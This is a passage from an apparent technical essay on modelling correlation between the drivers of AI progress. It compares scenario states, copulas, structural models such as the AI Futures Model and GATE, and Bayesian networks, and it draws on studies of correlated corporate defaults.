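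The normal model is also an assumption, and there is little reason to trust its 0.35% over any other number of that size. For less extreme outcomes, the weights matter more than the number of states. Moving 10 percentage points from the trend state to the fast state in the 25/50/25 version raises the chance of exceeding 8 from 10.1% to 14.0%, a larger change than switching to any other version with states would make. A forecaster who is that unsure of the weights gains little from adding a fourth or fifth state on the same scale.

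### Exact results for drivers with a few levels

If each driver can take only a few levels, such as low, medium and high, a finite number of states can reproduce any joint distribution exactly. For two drivers, the joint distribution is a table of probabilities. A state in which the drivers are independent contributes a simple table, in which every entry is the state's weight multiplied by one probability for each driver:

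P(compute = *x*, algorithms = *y*) = Σ *w*ₛ P(*x* | *s*) P(*y* | *s*)

The smallest number of such tables that add up to the original is called its nonnegative rank. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, explain that this rank can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. Two drivers with three levels each therefore never need more than three states.

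The forecaster can use the level of compute itself as the state. Compute is then fixed within each state, so it can't be correlated with anything there. But this saves no work, because the forecaster needs two probabilities for the level of compute and two for algorithms at each of the three compute levels. That makes eight, the same number as for the full table.

Some tables need all three states. Suppose compute and algorithms are always at the same level, and each of the three levels has a probability of one third. A state that allowed both "low, low" and "high, high" would also allow "low, high", because the drivers are independent within a state. Since the two drivers' levels never differ, each level needs its own state.

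Three drivers can require many more states. Montúfar (2010) proves in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* that, when *q* is a prime or a power of a prime, *N* drivers with *q* levels each can need *q*^(*N* − 1) states but never more. Three drivers with three levels each can therefore need 3² = 9 states.

Some cases need all nine states. Suppose the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the only possible combinations are the nine whose levels add up to 0, 3 or 6, such as 0-0-0, 0-1-2 and 1-1-1. Any two of these differ in at least two drivers. A state that allowed two of them would also allow a mixture that differs from one of them in a single driver, and no such mixture is among the nine. Each combination therefore needs its own state.

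In the worst case, three drivers need nine states and 62 probabilities, more than twice the 26 in the full joint distribution. Six drivers need 243 states and 3,158 probabilities, compared with 728 in the full joint distribution. Scenario states would be a bad method if real drivers behaved like this, but the worst case requires the level of one driver to follow from the other two by a rule that has no plausible economic meaning. When a common cause with three levels produces the correlation, three states are enough for any number of drivers.

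Drivers that vary continuously are different. No finite number of states with independent drivers can reproduce a correlated normal pair exactly. A formula that the mathematician Gustav Mehler published in 1866 shows why. With both drivers measured in standard deviations from their averages and *r* for their correlation, the joint density is

φ(*x*) φ(*y*) × [1 + *r* *h*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*y*) + *r*² *h*₂(*x*)*h*₂(*y*) + *r*³ *h*₃(*x*)*h*₃(*y*) + …]

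where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are fixed polynomials. Each state adds one product of a function of *x* and a function of *y*. The formula is a sum of infinitely many such products, and no finite sum can equal it.

The terms shrink quickly unless the correlation is strong. For a correlation of 0.5, the coefficients are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Three products can cover at most the first three terms, so the largest coefficient left over is 0.125. For a correlation of 0.9, the largest left over is 0.73.

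### What Wyner's common information measures

In 1975 the information theorist Aaron Wyner proposed a measure of how much two quantities have in common, but it does not determine how many states a forecaster needs.

Wyner's common information is the smallest amount of information that the two quantities together can carry about a state variable that makes them conditionally independent. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

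For a normal pair with a positive correlation *r*, *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) proves that the answer is

Common information = ½ log₂[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

A single normally distributed common cause, like the one used in this section, achieves this minimum. The common information is 0.79 bits for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.12 bits for a correlation of 0.9.

Mutual information, a better-known measure, is the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives formulas for both measures. For a correlation of 0.5, the mutual information is only 0.21 bits, so learning the gain in compute reveals little about the gain in algorithms. But making the two gains independent takes almost four times as much information about their common cause.

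Common information measures how much the drivers reveal about their common cause, not how many states are needed to represent it. The pair has 0.79 bits of common information, less than the 1 bit in two equally likely states, yet no finite number of states can reproduce the pair. The common cause has infinitely many possible levels, but noise hides most of the detail.

Common information can also be small when the drivers have few levels and the number of states is large. Yu and Tan show that common information is at most the logarithm of the nonnegative rank, and that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In a version of their example, two drivers each have ten levels and are always at the same level, and each level is twice as likely as the one below it. The drivers need ten states, but their common information is under 2 bits because most of the probability is in the top few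 levels.

The measure comes from communication problems, where the average over many repetitions matters. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) describes common information as the amount of shared randomness per pair that two separate machines need to generate many correlated pairs, if small errors are acceptable. A related measure, common entropy, applies to generating a single pair exactly. The paper proves that both are NP-hard to compute for general tables of probabilities, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This matters little for two drivers with three levels each, because three states are always enough.

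Common information also does not identify the cause of a correlation. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two microphones that record the same speaker, each with its own background noise. The recordings are independent once the voice is known. Common information is a number of bits and would be the same if the shared sound were an engine. A forecaster who knows that compute and algorithms have 0.79 bits of common information still has to work out whether investment, automation or something else is responsible.

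### States built from separate causes

Each separate cause multiplies the number of states, as in the earlier example of investment and war. Two causes with two levels each, such as money and research automation, make four states, and three causes with three levels each would make 27.

The following version of the five-year example uses four equally likely states, again with invented figures. More money raises all three drivers, but it raises compute the most. Automation raises algorithms and data and leaves compute unchanged.

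| State | Compute | Algorithms | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample money, automated research | 3.56 | 2.60 | 1.36 | 7.52 |
| Ample money, little automation | 3.56 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 6.32 |
| Scarce money, automated research | 2.44 | 2.12 | 1.12 | 5.68 |
| Scarce money, little automation | 2.44 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 4.48 |

The spread within the states (0.57 for compute, 0.42 for algorithms and 0.30 for data) keeps each driver's overall standard deviation at its original value. The correlations now differ from pair to pair. Compute has a correlation of 0.28 with algorithms and 0.21 with data, because only money links it to them. Algorithms and data have a correlation of 0.48 because they share both causes.

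These states handle the pattern of 2026 better, when compute grew more slowly while algorithms improved faster. They give a 1.2% chance that compute gains less than 2.2 orders of magnitude and algorithms gain more than 2.6, compared with 0.4% under the three investment states. If the gains are exactly 2.2 and 2.6, Bayes' theorem gives a weight of 85% to the state with scarce money and automated research. The forecast for data then rises from 1.0 to 1.13, whereas it stayed at 1.0 under the three investment states.

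With a fourth state on the investment scale, compute and algorithms would still have risen and fallen together. Once a forecaster has three states for one cause, adding states for a second cause is usually more useful than dividing the first more finely.

The two causes can be correlated. Investors may put more money into AI when research is automated, and the forecaster can represent this by adjusting the states' weights. If the first and last states in the table have weights of 35% each and the middle two have 15% each, the correlation between compute and algorithms rises from 0.28 to 0.41.

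Each added cause multiplies the number of states, but the number of judgements about the drivers can grow more slowly. If the effects of money and automation add up, as they do in the table, the forecaster has to estimate six shifts, one for each cause's effect on each driver, instead of twelve averages. A third cause with two levels would double the number of states to eight but add only three shifts. This shortcut fails if the causes interact. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments, for example, so automation may do more for algorithms when there is plenty of money. The forecaster would then have to make a separate judgement for the state with both ample money and automation.

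DeVuyst's *Moment preserving approximations of multivariate probability distributions for decision and policy analysis* develops a multivariate form of Gaussian quadrature, which the forecaster can also use to match moments for several causes at once. The simplest approach combines the three-value rules for each cause. With two independent normal causes, this produces nine states, but the four in which both causes are extreme each have a weight of only 1/36. The forecaster can keep the number of states manageable by merging rare states with their neighbours, provided the merged states have similar forecasts for each driver. The two middle states in the table have similar totals, 6.32 and 5.68, but merging them would remove the distinction between plentiful chips and automated research.

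## Correlation that remains within a state

Drivers can stay correlated even when the forecaster knows the state. AI forecasting has too few resolved cases to show how often this happens, but economists have tested for the same kind of remaining correlation in company defaults. They found it but disagreed about its cause.

### Testing independence on company defaults

Banks often assume that defaults are conditionally independent given economic conditions and each firm's finances. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested this assumption using monthly data from 1979 to 2004 on 2,770 US non-financial firms, with 495 defaults.

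They first estimated each firm's default intensity, the average rate at which a firm in its condition defaults. The estimate used four variables: the firm's financial cushion against its debts, its stock return over the past year, the return on the S&P 500 index, and the interest rate on three-month US government debt.

Defaults bunch together in recessions even if they are independent given the firms' default intensities, so Das and colleagues changed the time scale. They added up the intensities of all surviving firms over time and began a new unit each time the running total rose by one expected default. Units are therefore shorter in recessions than in calm periods. If the intensities are correct and the defaults are conditionally independent, defaults arrive randomly at a constant average rate on this scale, as in a Poisson process.

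That prediction is easy to check. Divide the new time into bins that each contain *c* expected defaults. The chance of *k* defaults in a bin should then be

P(*k*) = e^(−*c*) × *c*^*k* ÷ *k*!

This distribution's mean and variance are both *c*. Across 58 bins with 8 expected defaults each, the variance should have been about 8, but it was 14.9. Independent defaults would produce this much variation about once in 10,000 samples. Das and colleagues rejected the prediction for all five bin sizes they tried, from 2 to 10 expected defaults.

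The four variables still explained most of the clustering. When the gaps between defaults were scaled to the same average length, their variance was 4.15 in calendar time and 1.17 in the new time, compared with 0.89 for a Poisson process. Das and colleagues could reproduce the remaining clustering by adding a correlation of 0.01 to 0.04 between the normal variables they used to simulate defaults. An earlier study, which had not removed the effect of economic conditions, estimated this correlation at about 0.14 for firms in different sectors.

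The test cannot separate dependent defaults from incorrect intensities, because either would produce excess clustering. Das and colleagues added growth in industrial production as a fifth variable and still rejected the prediction.

### A hidden common factor

An unmeasured common cause may explain the remaining correlation. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) multiplied every firm's default intensity by the same hidden factor, which drifts over time. They inferred its level from whether defaults arrived faster or slower than the observed variables predicted. They estimated that the factor's effect on default rates was about three times as large in 2001 as in 1995.

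To measure how this affects the tail, they forecast how many of the 1,813 firms active in January 1998 would default within five years. They compared three versions of the model, which all give each firm the same default probability and differ only in the dependence between firms.

| Hidden factor | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |
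| Same starting level, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

The actual number was 195, which is far outside the range of the first version but only around the 91st percentile of the third. Almost half of the rise in the 99th percentile comes from uncertainty about the factor's starting level. An AI forecaster who doesn't know how far developers have already automated their research has the same problem, even before considering how that automation might change.

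The hidden factor barely improved predictions of which firms would default, but it did improve forecasts of the yearly totals. In forecasts made without the factor, the actual number of defaults was below the 1st percentile in 1994 and above the 99.9th in 1990 and 2001. A forecaster who checked only the individual predictions would have missed this error.

A hidden factor does not identify a cause. Schwenkler's *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty* describes it as a residual that captures whatever correlation the observed variables leave unexplained. Even with 25 years of data, Duffie and colleagues struggled to estimate how quickly the factor's effects fade.

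### Other explanations for the same correlation

The leftover correlation might also come from a poor model of each firm's risk. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, repeated the test with almost the same default histories but different variables, and could no longer reject independence. They replaced the short-term interest rate with the gap between long- and short-term rates. They also added industrial production and each firm's size, ratio of liquid assets to short-term liabilities, and share of debt due soon.

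An extended version of the paper, in Nielsen's *Essays on Correlation Modelling* (2011), covers 2,557 firms and 370 defaults. At the 5% level, 30 of 54 tests rejected the Poisson prediction with the original variables, but only one did with the new variables.

Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, found that more than half of all defaults occurred around the 1st and 15th of the month, when most bonds pay interest and a firm in trouble is likely to miss a payment. After they modelled these dates and estimated each month's default intensities only from earlier information, most of the rejections of conditional independence disappeared. Some of the apparent dependence between firms had come from these shared payment dates.

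Passing the test does not prove independence either. Nielsen describes a simulation of 2,000 firms, half with a good credit rating and half with a poor one. Whenever a poorly rated firm defaulted, 1% of the well-rated firms immediately lost their good rating, which made them ten times as likely to default. None of the tests detected this direct contagion. The time scale already accounted for the downgraded firms' higher risk, so their later defaults looked no more frequent than expected. In *Correlation in Corporate Defaults* (2008), a discussion of an early draft, Duffie credited Lando and Nielsen with explaining this weakness in a test he had helped develop.

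The evidence on contagion is mixed. Lando and Nielsen tested for it separately and found none. The extended version does find that recent defaults weaken other firms' financial cushions, but this raises the average default intensity by only about 4%. By contrast, *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) finds strong evidence of contagion after allowing for both observed and hidden common factors.

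Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a separate default. Nielsen points out that an earlier paper by Azizpour and Giesecke included 24 simultaneous railway defaults, 22 of them by companies that belonged to Penn Central. Counting those 22 separately makes one corporate collapse look like contagion.

More data would help with only some of these questions. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) uses 104 years of default totals to test whether two kinds of contagion can be distinguished from a changing economic environment. The kind in which each default adds to the danger for other firms can be, at least for issuers as a whole and for those with low credit ratings. If a single default can trigger the full effect and later ones add nothing, the contagion is largely indistinguishable from a changing environment.

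### What carries over to AI forecasting

The same three explanations apply in AI when compute and algorithms both exceed their forecasts during a boom. They may share a cause that the states leave out, such as a change in government policy. More compute may have directly improved algorithms. Or the forecaster may have set both averages for a boom too low, in which case the remedy is to forecast each driver better, because adding correlation would leave the averages wrong.

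Economists could test their explanations against hundreds of defaults and several recessions, but AI has a single history, in which its drivers have mostly risen. Suppose a forecaster measured how far compute and algorithms deviated from the values expected in the state in each of ten years, and found a correlation of 0.2 between the deviations. Even if the years were independent and the deviations normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.7. The forecaster would need almost 100 such years to distinguish a measured correlation of 0.2 from zero.

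The size of the leftover correlation does not carry over either, because its effect depends on how many quantities the forecaster adds up. For *n* quantities with equal variances and a correlation of *r* between every pair, correlation multiplies the variance of the total by

1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*

A pairwise correlation of 0.01 would multiply the variance of a total of 1,813 quantities by 19, but it would raise the variance of a total of three by only 2%. Leftover correlation that would ruin a bank's loss forecast could therefore be harmless in a forecast with three drivers, where even a correlation of 0.2 raises the variance by only 40%.

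### Adding a state or a shared factor

If the forecaster can name the missing cause, the simplest remedy is to add states for it. Suppose the cause has two equally likely levels within each of the three investment states of the five-year example. The higher level raises every driver by 0.45 of its within-state standard deviation, and the lower level lowers each driver by the same amount. This produces a correlation of 0.45², or about 0.2, between any two drivers within each investment state.

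Splitting each investment state by the level of this cause gives six states, and the drivers are independent within each. The chance that the total exceeds 8 orders of magnitude rises from 10.1% to 10.9%, and the chance that it exceeds 10 orders of magnitude rises from 0.05% to 0.10%.

A forecaster who suspects a missing cause but cannot name it can use a shared factor, as Duffie and colleagues did. The formula is the one used earlier for a continuous, normally distributed cause, now applied within each state, with *Z* for the factor's level:

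Driver = its average in the state + its standard deviation in the state × (√0.2 × *Z* + √0.8 × independent noise)

Any two drivers then have a correlation of √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.2 within the state. The multipliers can also differ between drivers. For example, a factor for unexpected success in automating research could have a large multiplier for algorithms, a smaller one for data and zero for compute.

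Duffie and colleagues recommend allowing for missing factors because modelers tend to overlook some important ones. Before the subprime mortgage crisis, for example, most models of mortgage losses ignored how well lenders had documented borrowers' finances. Someone forecasting AI progress would have to choose a missing factor's strength largely by judgement. *Particle MCMC in forecasting frailty correlated default models with expert opinion* (2023) provides a precedent by combining expert opinion with default data to estimate a hidden-factor model.

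### Stating a within-state correlation

The forecaster can also state the correlation directly. In the five-year example, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of drivers within a state gives covariances of 0.048 for compute and algorithms, 0.032 for compute and data, and 0.024 for algorithms and data. Together they raise the total's within-state variance by 2 × 0.104 = 0.208, from 0.58 to 0.788, and its standard deviation from 0.76 to 0.89.

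The following table leaves the state weights and averages unchanged and assumes that the drivers follow a joint normal distribution within each state.

| Within-state correlation | Overall correlation | Chance above 8 | Chance above 9 | Chance above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 9.3% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 12.0% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

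A within-state correlation of 0.2 hardly changes the chance of exceeding 8, because the fast state averages 7.8 and widening the spread around that average moves little probability across the threshold. A total of 10 is 2.9 standard deviations above the fast state's average without the correlation and 2.5 with it, which makes a total that high more than three times as likely.

With equal multipliers, the shared factor gives exactly the same results as the row for 0.2. Six states give a lower chance of exceeding 10 because the added cause has only two levels, and neither is extreme.

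The correlation can differ between pairs of drivers. If only compute and algorithms are correlated, with the value of 0.42 estimated earlier for the direct effect of compute on research, the chance of exceeding 8 is again 10.9% and the chance of exceeding 10 is 0.16%.

Negative correlations are also possible, for instance if a shortage of one driver leads developers to make more progress on the others. A single shared factor cannot make all three pairs of compute, algorithms and data negatively correlated, because if it pushes compute and algorithms in opposite directions, data must either move with one of them or not respond to the factor. To make all three correlations negative, the forecaster would have to specify them directly.

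Correlation within the states also raises the overall correlation. Half of each driver's variance lies within the states, so a within-state correlation of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the 0.5 the states already produce. A forecaster who still believes the overall correlation is 0.5 has to move the outer states closer to the trend, from 1 to 0.87 of each driver's original standard deviation, and widen the spread within every state to compensate. The chance of exceeding 8 is then 9.3%, lower than with independent drivers in each state, but the chance of exceeding 10 is still 0.18%.

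The evidence on AI does not even show whether the correlation within a state is positive or negative. Raising it from −0.2 to 0.2 changes the chance of a total above 8 by less than 2 percentage points, so it is reasonable to treat the drivers as independent within states when forecasting that outcome. The same change makes a total above 10 about 40 times as likely, so a forecast of such an extreme outcome should give a range of probabilities.

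## Stating the dependence directly

A forecaster who can specify a correlation within each state could instead drop the states and specify one for the whole forecast, usually with a copula. Other methods derive the dependence from causes. Structural models calculate it from equations that link the drivers, while cross-impact tables and Bayesian networks build it from judgements about how one event changes the probability of another.

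### Joining separate distributions with a copula

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen pattern of dependence. It works with percentiles instead of the original values. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has the form

P(*X* ≤ *x* and *Y* ≤ *y*) = *C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*))

Here *F*(*x*) is the percentile of *x* in the distribution of *X*, *G*(*y*) is the percentile of *y* in the distribution of *Y*, and *C* is the copula. A forecaster can therefore choose each driver's distribution first and the dependence between them afterwards.

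Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, propose the normal copula, which borrows its pattern of dependence from the joint normal distribution. For compute and algorithms, each run of a simulation has three steps:

1. Draw two values from a joint normal distribution with the chosen correlation.
2. Convert each value to its percentile.
3. Look up the gain in compute at the first percentile and the gain in algorithms at the second.

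In the five-year example, these steps only reproduce the joint normal model, because the drivers are already normal. The steps become useful if, for example, the forecaster thinks electricity shortages limit how far compute can exceed its average. Compute then needs a skewed distribution, but the dependence between the drivers can stay the same.

Forecasters usually state the dependence as a rank correlation, which is the correlation between the drivers' percentiles. An ordinary correlation changes with the scale. The correlation of 0.5 between compute and algorithms applies to gains in orders of magnitude. For the same gains expressed as multiples, it is only 0.20. The rank correlation is the same on both scales, since taking logarithms does not change the order of the outcomes. For a normal copula with correlation *r*,

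Rank correlation = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(*r* ÷ 2)

With *r* = 0.5 this gives 0.48.

A copula needs fewer judgements than states do. For six drivers with three levels each, the forecaster states 12 probabilities and 15 correlations, a total of 27, compared with 38 numbers for three states. But the correlations have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives compute a correlation of 0.8 with both algorithms and data, and thinks algorithms and data are unrelated. Measure each driver in its own standard deviations, and consider the quantity algorithms + data − 1.6 × compute. Its variance would be

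1 + 1 + 1.6² − 2 × 1.6 × 0.8 − 2 × 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.56

A variance can't be negative, so no joint distribution has these correlations. The correlation between algorithms and data would have to be at least 0.28. A table of correlations is positive definite if it passes this test for every such combination. Correlations in a forecast built from states always pass this test because they come from an actual distribution.

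Clemen and Reilly use a hypothetical airline's decision about whether to buy a plane to show how much errors in the correlations matter. Four quantities determine the profit, and four of their six correlations are not zero. Treating the quantities as independent would give a standard deviation of profit of $23,628 instead of $20,206. Clemen and Reilly then moved each of the four correlations up or down by 0.25, roughly the average error when they asked students to judge correlations. Five of the 81 resulting tables were impossible. In half of the others, the standard deviation stayed within 13% of the original. The five-year example is more sensitive, at least in the tail. Its estimated chance of a total above 8 is 8.9%, but the true chance would be 6.1% if all three correlations were 0.25 too high, or 11.3% if they were 0.25 too low.

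The normal copula's main weakness is in extreme cases. The table gives the chance that algorithmic progress is in the top part of its distribution when compute is in the same part of its own distribution. The three states are those weighted 25%, 50% and 25%.

| Part of the distribution | Independent drivers | Three states | Normal copula, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 68% | 67% |
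| Top 10% | 10% | 28% | 32% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 3.7% | 13% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |

The link weakens as the outcomes become more extreme, and in the limit it disappears. That is a poor assumption if the most extreme gains in compute and algorithms would have the same cause, such as AI systems taking over research and chip design. The three states represent this case even less well, but the forecaster can fix that by adding a state for the shared cause. A forecaster using a copula can switch to the *t* copula, which divides all of a run's normal values by one shared random number. That number is occasionally small, which makes all the values extreme together. With a common setting (four degrees of freedom) and a correlation of 0.5, the chance in the last column would level off at about 25%. There is no record of extreme AI outcomes from which to choose between the two copulas.

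Rank correlations also cannot describe a relationship that changes direction. A mild chip shortage might push researchers to find more efficient algorithms, while a severe one leaves them unable to run experiments. A single correlation between chip supply and algorithmic progress would be near zero, but a forecaster can represent the relationship with three states for chip supply, giving the middle state the highest average algorithmic progress.

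A stated correlation is also hard to critique. A critic who thinks 0.5 is too high cannot tell whether the forecaster overrated the effect of investment or forgot that developers economise when chips are scarce. Clemen and Reilly themselves think conditional judgements are more suitable when experts reason from causes.

### Equations that link the drivers

In a structural model, the forecaster writes equations for how the drivers affect one another, then draws values for the equations' uncertain constants. The simulation produces the correlation between drivers. Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which compute determines algorithmic progress, is a small example.

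The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is much larger. In it, effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how skilled it is at choosing experiments and learning from them ("research taste"). Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a developer can run. Experiments multiplied by research taste give research effort. This effort improves algorithms, which raises effective compute and restarts the cycle.

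Whether this cycle speeds up depends on two constants. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *T* for research taste. With the number of experiments held fixed,

Growth rate of *A* = constant × *T* ÷ *A*^β

As before, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose *T* is proportional to *A*^*m*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*m* − β). For taste to double, *A* has to double 1/*m* times, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^((*m* − β) ÷ *m*). Each doubling of taste therefore takes

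2^(β ÷ *m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, give 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer. If *m* is greater than β, the doublings get faster.

The constants are uncertain, so the simulations differ widely. With the parameter estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, successive doublings speed up in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Each doubling in that earlier model took about 70% as long as the last. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% speed up at least that much. (A superhuman coder matches a leading company's best programmers but is much faster and runs in many copies.) By Bayes' theorem, a superhuman coder in 2027 is therefore about twice as likely in simulations with that much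 speedup as in the whole set.

Short timelines and fast takeoff, the rapid progress that may follow once AI automates research, are therefore correlated in the model. Part of this correlation comes from the equations, because some constants strengthen the effects of automation both before and after AI masters coding. Another part comes from correlations the authors specified directly between the parameters for how quickly coding skill and research taste improve, so the rise from 17% to 35% is partly an assumption. Compute also adds to the correlation, because it grows more slowly in later years in the model, and a takeoff that begins later therefore tends to be slower.

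Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, doubted this result when the model came out. If AI takes longer to master research, developers will have accumulated far more chips by then, and the first methods to succeed may be inefficient enough to leave a lot of room for improvement. Both would make a late takeoff very fast. A forecaster using states would have had to choose the direction of the correlation openly, by forecasting a faster or slower takeoff in the "late" state. In the AI Futures Model, a reader has to filter the simulations to find that direction.

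The model also implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeats an earlier warning about this. In the five-year example, that would mean a correlation of 1 between the two. With the other correlations still at 0.5, the chance of a total above 8 would rise from 8.9% to 10.0%. Lifland thinks data could be either more or less of a bottleneck than this implies, and that modelling it would probably lengthen timelines a little.

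The group's forecasts have changed since December. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that new measurements of AI's time horizon and other evidence moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so evidence about coding affected forecasts of the later milestone too. The *Q2.5* update then lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs because developers must train a model before they benefit from better algorithms. The shares of 38%, 17% and 35% predate the *Q2.5* update.

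METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters and draws its basic assumptions independently. It reaches broadly similar conclusions, which suggests that much of the detail is unnecessary for forecasting dates.

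Linking two drivers in an equation does not guarantee that they will be correlated across simulations. In the simpler model, compute feeds into algorithmic progress, but it follows the same path in every simulation, growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Because compute does not vary between simulations, it cannot be correlated with algorithmic progress across them.

### Models with investment inside them

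Both of these models take the growth of compute as given. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, derives it from investment in chips and in hardware and software research. The resulting effective compute automates work, which raises economic output, and some of that output is reinvested. This is the loop that causes problems for investment states, and GATE handles it by calculating each variable step by step through time.

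By default, GATE does not sample its parameters. Users enter values or choose a preset, such as the median, 5th or 95th percentile of every parameter. Setting every parameter to its 95th percentile produces a point scenario that is rarer than it looks. In the five-year example, it would give a total of 8.96, which has a 2.3% chance of being exceeded if the correlations are 0.5 and a 0.3% chance if the drivers are independent. Epoch AI presents the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, so they come without probabilities. GATE also acknowledges that leaving out data could make its timelines too optimistic.

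An earlier model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did use sampling. It simulates how rising investment and AI's own contributions to research increase effective compute. Open Philanthropy's median estimate is that going from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take about three years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 samples of the parameters, plus a second set with lower training requirements. It does not specify whether the draws were correlated, so a reader cannot tell how much of the spread in the results depends on that choice.

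Davidson's model originally put AI that can do all cognitive tasks at around 2040. The AI Futures Model's developers say that compute and algorithms have both grown faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the inputs brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Positive correlation would tend to produce two surprises in the same direction, but a single pair is weak evidence for it.

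Building a structural model requires different judgements from defining scenario states. Experts have to estimate quantities such as β, which few people have intuitions about, but some of these quantities can be checked against data. Structural models can also represent feedback and timing, which a handful of states cannot. Critics can challenge any equation, but they will find it harder to challenge the overall dependence, because it results from all the equations together.

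### Cross-impact tables and Bayesian networks

In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, forecasters estimate how the probability of each event would change if another occurred. The following table applies the method to the earlier version of the example with two equally likely states, boom and bust. "High" means above average.

| | Probability of a boom | Probability of high compute | Probability of high algorithmic progress |
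|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| If there is a boom | – | 79% | 79% |
| If compute is high | 79% | – | 67% |
| If algorithmic progress is high | 79% | 67% | – |

Each row after the first assumes that one event has happened. The table contains nine probabilities, but only six are free, because both ways of calculating the chance that two events happen together have to agree:

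P(boom) × P(high compute | boom) = P(high compute) × P(boom | high compute)

Since all three starting probabilities are equal, the table has to be symmetrical. An expert who filled in the cells one at a time could easily break this rule.

Even a consistent table doesn't fully determine the joint distribution. Three yes-or-no events have seven free probabilities, and the table supplies six. The missing one is the chance that all three events happen, which could be anything from 29% to 33%. If there is a boom and compute is high, the chance of high algorithmic progress could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 85%. The two-state forecast gives 79%, because it treats the drivers as independent within each state. The number of missing probabilities grows quickly with more events. Six events have 63 free probabilities, of which pairwise judgements supply 21.

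A simulation that applies the impacts one after another can also count the same influence twice. A boom raises the odds of high algorithmic progress from 1:1 to 79:21, a probability of 79%. High compute on its own doubles the original odds, which gives 67%. Applying both gives 88%, but the table implies that the probability in a boom is 79% whether or not compute is high. The simulation overshoots because it treats the rise to 67% as a direct effect of compute, when in this example the whole rise comes from the boom.

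A Bayesian network avoids this by separating direct influences from indirect ones. The forecaster draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then gives the probabilities of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution. The arrows must not form a loop, so a forecaster who thinks better algorithms attract investment and investment improves algorithms needs separate variables for different years.

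Scenario states are the simplest Bayesian network, with arrows from the state to every driver and none between the drivers. Adding an arrow from compute to algorithms represents the direct effect of having more chips for experiments. The forecaster then needs four probabilities of high algorithmic progress instead of two:

| | Compute high | Compute low |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 84% | 60% |
| Bust | 40% | 16% |

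These invented figures keep the overall chance of high algorithmic progress at 79% in a boom and 21% in a bust. But within each state, that chance now depends on compute, so learning that compute was high raises the chance of high algorithmic progress to 75%, compared with 67% without this dependence.

The number of probabilities an arrow adds depends on how many levels the variables have. With three states and six drivers at three levels each, one extra arrow between two drivers raises the total from 38 to 50. A second arrow into the same driver would raise it to 86. This is why Clemen and Reilly describe analysts as searching for conditional independence, which lets them leave arrows out.

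A Bayesian network is the easiest of these methods to criticise in detail, because someone who disagrees can point to a missing arrow or a single probability. Clemen and Reilly give the example of a nuclear reactor, where engineers can judge how likely the containment vessel is to fail if particular subsystems have failed. AI forecasters know less about what drives AI progress than engineers know about reactors, so they have reason to keep the network small.

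### States on top of a structural model

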